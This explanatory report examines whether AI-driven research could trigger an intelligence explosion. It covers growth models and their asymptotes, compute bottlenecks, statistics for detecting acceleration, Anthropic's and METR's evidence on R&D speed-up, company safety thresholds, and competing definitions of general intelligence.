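In September 2026 Alan Chan and 21 co-authors published a working paper quantifying this argument. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They urge governments to act, Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the mechanism: only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. A Chinese press report by 董静, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives the paper's central estimates of r as roughly 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data on three subfields of AI research.

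Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a mathematical paper from October, work through an example with Chan and colleagues' central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The ratio r is then 1.386 and the difference λ − β is 0.39. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, which is a growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 4.5 = 0.154 per month, where ln is the natural logarithm. Solving the equation puts the blow-up at

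1 ÷ ((λ − β) × starting growth rate) = 1 ÷ (0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.7 months.

Here is how A would grow in that time, next to steady doubling every 4.5 months:

| Months | Steady doubling | Accelerating loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 26 |
| 16 | 12 | 4,100 |

The date of the blow-up depends on what "doubling every 4.5 months" means. The calculation above treats it as the growth rate on the first day. Because growth speeds up at once, the first doubling then takes only 3.94 months. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 19 months. Chan and colleagues use this second meaning in their calculation. Each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is roughly ten times as fast as at the start.

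Neither group treats the blow-up as a forecast. Chan and colleagues read the infinite value as the point where the model stops working, and they expect physical limits to push r below 1 eventually. Li and colleagues call their dates illustrations. The example assumes that AI does all the research from the first day and that every improvement immediately helps with the next, and it leaves out shortages of computing power and data. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*, Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

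The parameters are uncertain too. One estimate that Chan and colleagues cite gives r a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.73 and 2.09, a range that includes both fizzling out and running away. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to that range and got a 74 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait for the blow-up is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 per cent chance that it takes more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r just above 1 give enormous delays. With r = 1.01, the blow-up would be more than fifty years away.

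The λ of 1.40 is especially suspect. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord, following Jones, takes λ to be at most 1. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and there is no blow-up. But it is a little unfair to change λ alone, because when effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, the record can be used to estimate only the ratio of the two parameters. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.72 would fit equally well. The ratio is then still 1.386, but the blow-up comes after about 23 months, so knowing r exactly is not enough to predict the date.

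### Faster than exponential, but with no asymptote

With a power of A on the right-hand side, everything that grows faster than exponentially has an asymptote. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. Take

dA/dt = k × A × log A.

This could describe a population of A researchers who each benefit slightly from the others' work, so that each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of A. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially. If A goes from 10 to 100 in the first interval, it reaches 10,000 after the second and 100 million after the third. After ten intervals it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, but it is still finite on every date. Ord concedes that few continuous equations behave like this, and that a slightly stronger tendency for ideas to get harder to find would eliminate the effect.

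Ord's more important reason for doubting asymptotes is that improvement comes in rounds. A new model cannot help with research until somebody has designed and trained it, and training takes weeks or months. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, however small, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so A cannot become infinite by any date.

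To get an asymptote, the generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. If the nth round takes 1/2ⁿ years, the total is one year, but if it takes 1/n years, the total (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …) grows without limit. Chalmers's "speed explosion" reaches a limit because each generation takes half as long as the last. Once the generation times shrink fast enough, the size of the gains hardly matters, and adding 1 to A in every round is sufficient. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, yet there is no asymptote. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, which is enough to produce an asymptote.

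Ord considers it very unlikely that the time needed for each round of self-improvement can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting a harness might take seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The quick rounds improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements while the slow ones limited progress. He finds it more plausible that growth starts at the pace set by human research, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally levels off.

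Li and colleagues reach the same result by a different route. They add a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research, and prove that in their model any such delay, even a day, removes the blow-up whatever the value of r. So the worked example no longer has a blow-up date once training takes time. Growth is still extraordinary, since with a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof does not cover a system that also has some way to improve itself instantly.

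Even a real asymptote could be an artefact of the scale. If A is the average time a system works between mistakes, it goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100 per cent, which means only that the system no longer makes mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord thinks the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, is such a measure. It could become infinite for routine computer work while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

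### What could hold research effort back

AI research uses chips both to run the AI researchers and to run the experiments they design. The model includes only the first use. Automation might turn thousands of researchers into millions, but they would share roughly the same supply of chips for their experiments.

Whether this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experimenting, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is high if one input can easily replace the other and low if each is of little use without the other. In the table, labour and computing power for experiments both start at 1 and have equal weight in a standard production formula, and then only labour increases.

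| Research labour | Output, elasticity ½ | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

In the first column, even a million times as much labour less than doubles the output. Better software would soon stop adding to effective research effort, so the loop would return to the case of constant effort, where growth is slower than exponential. In the last column, scarce computing power slows the loop but does not stop it.

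In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the first, labour and computing power were substitutes. The second allowed for the growing size of the leading models, since an idea tested on a small model may not work on a large one, and the two inputs became complements. The result therefore depends largely on whether small experiments are informative about large models. If they are, experiments need less computing power as software becomes more efficient, and the shortage eases as A rises. If useful experiments must grow with the largest models, the shortage persists.

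Better researchers could also get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully and stopping the hopeless ones early. But nobody knows how far this would go, because no company has ever had a thousand times more researchers per chip than its rivals. Settling the dispute will take experiments, as Whitfill and Anson Ho argued in November 2025 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI. Forethought is more confident, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

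Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in which AI improves only software from wider loops in which it also improves chip technology and then chip production. The wider loops would relieve the shortage of computing power, but each round of improvement would take a long time because it requires work in laboratories and factories.

A company could also slow the process on purpose by diverting part of its automated workforce from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety research. Li and colleagues calculate that diverting a constant share would only delay the blow-up. In the worked example, diverting half would move it from about 17 months to about 44. To turn the blow-up into ordinary exponential growth, the company would have to keep raising the diverted share, to 47 per cent when A is ten times its present level and 85 per cent when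 it is a thousand times that level.

### Whether anyone could tell

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that people already interpret the same facts in two ways. Some see AI tools in research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see a change as mundane as the move from paper to spreadsheets. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) argues that measurement can settle the question. It proposes estimating the exponent in the first equation by tracking how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability. The operator would certify the system as safe if the exponent is safely at or below 1, and shut it down if the exponent crosses a threshold.

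Ord's analysis contradicts this. If the speed of improvement is any function f(A), climbing a small step from A to A + dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A), and there is an asymptote only if all these times, up to infinite A, have a finite sum. Whether they do depends on the whole of f, but measurements cover only part of it. If the exponent is 2 until A reaches 1,000 and growth is merely exponential afterwards, every measurement up to that level will suggest a runaway that never happens. If the exponent is ½ up to 1,000 and 2 afterwards, the early measurements will suggest that there is no asymptote, even though there is one.

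Ord is right about this. The theorem of Jafari and colleagues is correct, but it requires the inequality to hold at every future level of capability, which no record of past levels can establish. Their other approach, deriving ceilings from power, cooling and bandwidth, is sounder in principle because such limits could apply at every level. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, but he warns against reading too much into accelerating growth. If A grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would rise faster than any exponential but never reach a vertical asymptote. And if the true exponent is close to 1, noisy data will not show whether it is above or below 1.

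A government has less need to know about infinity than about the coming year, and whether progress has been accelerating is a question that local data can answer. Li and colleagues ask how much data it would take. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments and each multiplies A by the same factor, 1 + h. If progress is steady, the average wait between improvements stays the same. If it is accelerating, each improvement shortens the next average wait by a fixed proportion. An observer sees the first n waits and then decides once which of the two is happening. For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

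n ≈ (12 × z² ÷ ℓ²)^(1/3), where ℓ = (λ − β) × ln(1 + h).

The value of z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. It is 1.645 if the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real acceleration are both 5 per cent. After k improvements, the two hypotheses differ by kℓ in the logarithm of the arrival rate. The evidence from each wait grows with the square of this difference, so the total evidence from n waits grows with n³, which is why the cube root appears.

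For improvements of 10 per cent each, ln 1.1 is 0.0953, so ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953 = 0.0372. Then 12 × 1.645² is 32.5, dividing by ℓ² gives about 23,500, and the cube root is 28.6, or about 29 improvements. For improvements of 1 per cent, ℓ is 0.00388 and the answer is about 129. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30 and 130. The table uses their exact numbers, shows average times in months, and assumes the same starting pace as before. The steady-progress column is the number of improvements times the initial wait.

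| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Time to observe them if progress accelerates | Time they would take if progress were steady | Time left before blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 18.6 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 1.7 |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer gets an answer while most of the time remains. With steps of 10 per cent, the answer comes after two-thirds of the time has gone and A has risen about 17-fold. With steps that each double A, it comes when progress is about ten times faster than at the start. The time left also varies by chance. In nine out of ten cases, it is between 4.4 and 6.9 months with 10 per cent steps and between 0.9 and 2.8 months with doublings.

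Any real observer would do worse than this. Li and colleagues assume an observer who knows the initial pace and exactly how strong any acceleration would be, sees every improvement when it happens, and knows that any acceleration began with the first one. They expect, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the initial pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. For 10 per cent steps that would mean 48 improvements, leaving less than three months. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of observations is enough, because a very weak acceleration looks like none at all. An observer who checked for acceleration after every improvement would also raise more false alarms than the formula allows for.

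There is also no natural unit of improvement. Outsiders see new AI models and published papers, some of which turn out to be wrong. Inside a company, someone would have to decide whether a month of small fixes to the training code counts as one improvement or fifty, and the table shows how much depends on that choice. Companies also know things that the model leaves out, such as how much of their research is done by AI. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

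Detection would also have to leave time to act. Li and colleagues calculate that, when each step doubles A, a response that takes twelve months must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. Their example starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so a government that began preparing on the first day, without waiting for detection, would still be too late in about 14 per cent of cases.

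### Von Foerster's population curve

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one equation of this type to two thousand years of world population, and it failed well before its blow-up date of 13 November 2026. In their equation, population is inversely proportional to the time remaining before that date, which is what the first equation gives with an exponent of 2. They also had a mechanism, which the economist Michael Kremer, whose work Ord describes, later modelled as a loop in which more people produce more ideas and better technology supports more people. Kremer found that over very long periods population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size.

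On such a curve, population doubles each time the remaining period halves. In 1960 there were about three billion people and 67 years to go, so the curve predicts six billion in 1993 and twelve billion in 2010. The real population reached six billion around 1999, only about six years later than predicted, but in 2010 it was about seven billion. An observer in the early 1990s would have seen a curve that had fitted for two millennia and was still not far off, even though it would fail badly within one more doubling.

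Population stopped following the curve because people who became richer and better educated chose to have smaller families, not because the Earth ran out of room. Technology kept improving, but the improvements no longer led to more children. The population totals that von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted showed no sign of this change beforehand.

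## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Von Foerster's curve failed because one link in its loop gave way. AI research also forms a loop with several links, and most published figures describe only one of them. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

1. the share of research work that AI does
2. the speed-up of single tasks
3. the speed-up of a whole research programme
4. the rate at which new models become more capable

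In an intelligence explosion, AI would keep raising the fourth. Most of the striking numbers from AI companies are about the first two.

### Why a rise in one need not raise the next

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The researchers spend 40 days writing and fixing code, 30 waiting for training runs to finish, 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and 10 checking one another's work. AI then takes over all the coding and does it ten times as fast.

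The coding now takes 4 days instead of 40, so the project takes 64 days and runs 100 ÷ 64 = 1.56 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here *p* is 0.4, so even instant coding would give a speed-up of only 1.67. The gain also shrinks if the AI produces so much code that checking takes 20 days instead of 10. The project then takes 74 days, and the speed-up falls to 1.35.

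Suppose the company's models had been gaining 10 points a year on some test, 5 from research and 5 from ever larger training runs. Research at 1.56 times the old speed would add at most 7.8 points a year. The larger runs would still add 5, for a total of at most 12.8.

| Quantity | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 0% | 100% | – |
| Days of coding | 40 | 4 | 10 |
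| Days for the project | 100 | 64 | 1.56 |
| Points gained per year | 10 | 12.8 | 1.28 |

The example leaves out the other projects that researchers can start while waiting for a training run. With AI's help, these may raise a team's output even if no project finishes much sooner, but only if there are enough chips for the extra runs. The fourth quantity can also rise even if the other three don't, if a company buys chips faster than before.

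### The share of the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The figure covers only production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders estimate 90 per cent or more, but they also include scripts and experimental code. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a thousand lines of routine tests count a hundred times as much as ten lines that contain a new training method.

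In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

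According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated that contribution, so both steps relied on Anthropic's own models. Written records may also capture what agents did more fully than what people decided in conversation, which would make the index overstate the agents' contribution.

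The jump from 1 to 26 per cent probably also exaggerates the underlying change. A task counts only after it moves from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have pushed a quarter of all the work over it.

Companies also count the hours that agents run. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Li and colleagues cite this figure but warn that it does not measure effective research effort. OpenAI noted that growth in computing power confounds its figures and that people still had to steer the work. At Anthropic, agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them by August, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. But agents there spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person's instructions or approval. If the sixfold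 figure includes this waiting, the agents do only about 1.2 hours of work for each human hour.

### Single tasks

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI as much as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures measure how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude does research, and Anthropic warns that they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

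In a second experiment, closer to real research, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

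Anthropic says that Claude at least matches skilled people when somebody has specified the experiment, but that a large gap remains in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The company says people are also still better at deciding which results to trust and noticing when an approach has reached a dead end.

OpenAI's main claim includes the same limit. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

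Anthropic has tried to measure the judgement that such tasks leave out. Its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It picked the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

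These results look like better-than-human judgement only because the staff had picked moments when the human went wrong. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still useful for comparing the two models, since both were tested on the same 129 moments.

### Whole research programmes

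The speed of a whole programme is much harder to measure, and most of the published figures are proxies. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. A later study of Anthropic's workforce, described in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, found that engineers were committing code about five times as often as six months earlier, but cautioned that more code is not necessarily better code.

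Employees' estimates are even higher. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double the figure of a few months earlier.

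Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, considers the October answers very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and a faster employee does not make the company faster by the same factor. Anthropic expressed a similar reservation about its March poll and cited METR research in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of software errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, the company would probably have left most of those errors alone, so the fixes did not bring the next model four years closer.

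Anthropic says that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 10 per cent of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 and 22 per cent by spring 2026, according to Business Today. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concluded from the evidence available in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

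### How fast the models improve

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of the fourth quantity. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, records which ones a model completes, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It says the horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four.

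The three examples do not show progress speeding up within those two years, though. There were about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Estimates for single models are too uncertain for this to be evidence of a slowdown.

METR then ran out of tasks long enough to locate a model's horizon, which requires tasks that the model often fails. Mythos Preview did so well on the longest ones that METR could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable until it has new tasks. On the current tasks, a later model with a horizon of 30 hours could look much the same as one with a horizon of 300.

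The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. According to Todd, Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024. Publicly released models have stayed close to that trend since. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025, and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gave that model 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 or 15 Epoch reports for the period since 2024. *Over eight months of progress in two* argued that Mythos Preview had jumped well ahead of Anthropic's own trend and might mark the start of a faster one, but later models would be needed to tell a lasting change from a single good result.

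#### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR was able to look at those later models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

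METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It thinks that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

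METR's estimate differs from the public picture partly because METR could include three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical report published with a release) was 1.7. Infobae attributes METR's higher number to the unreleased models.

The result depends on how METR does the calculation. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. To explain the 1.4, METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It further cautions that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. That could exaggerate the improvement,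 since Anthropic itself says Claude is strongest on well-specified work.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and that other changes, which probably mattered more at the start, account for the rest. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. People remain in charge, and they told METR that AI mostly assists them and does little research entirely on its own.

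Employees could feel 12 times as productive while the overall pace is 1.9 times as fast. If AI made 52 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the 80 per cent figure, on which the case for a feedback loop depends, remains a judgement that readers have to take on trust. CSET had complained in January that evidence on the subject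 depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. METR saw better evidence on its visit, but the public gained much less from it.

Even if every number is right, the trend in Anthropic's scores has steepened only once, when its slope roughly doubled around October 2025. In a runaway, the trend would keep getting steeper with each generation of models, and a year of data after one change is not enough to show that. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the visit.

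### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company reaches when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. It updated the threshold in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and said it did not believe its models had reached it.

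Estimates rose quickly after that. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi. The 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9 followed. The three estimates do not establish that the speed-up itself grew, since each drew on different models and the confidence interval around the last includes all three. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was among the experts who had expected much less, predicting a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

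Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

On 10 November Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true,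 because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction. But this makes the filing partly a forecast, so it does not prove that AI has already doubled the pace of progress.

METR's central estimates also imply that AI alone did not quite double the pace. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Given METR's error margins, the true value could easily be above or below two.

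In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's models still cannot produce the next generation by themselves, though that could soon change. He announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. In the terms of Ord's analysis, the waiting rule sets a minimum generation time. Fourteen days hardly matters while each round takes months, but it would slow progress considerably if rounds shrank to weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay or police the rule, which exempts safety work and lets the company decide what counts as safety work.

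### How strong the loop is

Two assessments from September were more sceptical. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause an explosion. He also read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

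METR's report, published two months later, weakens any argument that AI has made no difference to the pace of progress. But it refutes neither assessment, because a loop can double the pace once and then not increase it further, and METR did not estimate the returns ratio that determines whether the acceleration continues.

Naam's gap is also smaller than it sounds if the strength of the loop is growing. A factor of five would take between two and three doublings, and a factor of ten between three and four. Time horizons and employees' estimates of their own productivity have both doubled within months, but neither measures the strength of the loop. Time horizons measure how long a task a model can complete, and METR gives very little weight to the employees' estimates. To close the gap, AI would probably have to take over the parts of research that people still do, because under Amdahl's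 law those parts limit how much faster coding can speed up the whole.

### What would change researchers' minds

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The sample was not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. But the interviewers asked what evidence would change people's minds, and the answers predate the acceleration that METR reports, so nobody could have tailored them to METR's results.

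Coding came up most often. A professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rebuild much of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to write their models. A company researcher was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours and thought it was about five doublings away. If Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours, less than one and a half doublings remained by the spring of 2026. Some later model may already have passed 40 hours without METR being able to measure it.

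Others wanted a single demonstration. A researcher at a nonprofit would be impressed if an AI trained a model with seven billion parameters almost entirely by itself, even if it could not do so reliably. A doctoral student wanted an AI to propose a new method for the later stages of training and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Anthropic's supervision experiment comes close to meeting the student's test, but its result did not transfer cleanly to large models.

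The nonprofit researcher also suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, and thought it most useful to measure this directly inside the leading companies. Anthropic's employees already report more than a tenfold gain. METR has come closest so far to making such a measurement, and after its visit it estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress.

If companies kept their most advanced systems to themselves, a forecasting researcher would take that as a sign of fast takeoff. Anthropic's three unreleased models fit that description only loosely, since every model spends some time inside a company before its release.

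Several of the remaining answers concern judgement. An industry researcher would start to believe in an explosion if models got better at telling good research ideas from bad ones, including in fields whose papers they had not trained on. The doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field, and said that people cannot reliably recognise such ideas in advance. If that is right, it will be hard to test whether models have met the industry researcher's condition.

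## What makes an intelligence general

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before applies to well-specified tasks. A system could keep improving at such tasks for years without becoming generally intelligent. Whether any system has become general depends partly on what the word means. Researchers and companies have given at least seven answers, and these conflict as soon as one applies them to particular cases. Five cases bring out the conflict:

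- a chess engine that beats every human at chess and does nothing else
- a bundle of a thousand expert programs, with a switch that passes each request to the right one
- a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which holds a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length in an enormous table, and simply looks each reply up
- a current AI agent with an uneven profile, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy
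- an adult who never went to school

Nearly everyone would say that the unschooled adult is generally intelligent and the chess engine is not, so a definition that misclassifies either one needs a good justification.

### A shared factor and a list of abilities

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recount how the psychologist Charles Spearman named this pattern the general factor, or *g*. In the simplest model,

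score on a test = loading × *g* + a part specific to that test.

A test's loading measures how strongly the test depends on *g*. With standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56. The loadings come from differences between people, and machines may not differ from one another in the same pattern, so a single machine's test results are not enough to assign it a *g*.

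Later psychologists arranged mental abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. This model is now known as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew listed 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch.

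*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include McGrew, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, turned this theory into a score for machines. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". The score leaves out physical abilities and groups the rest into ten categories worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

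| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

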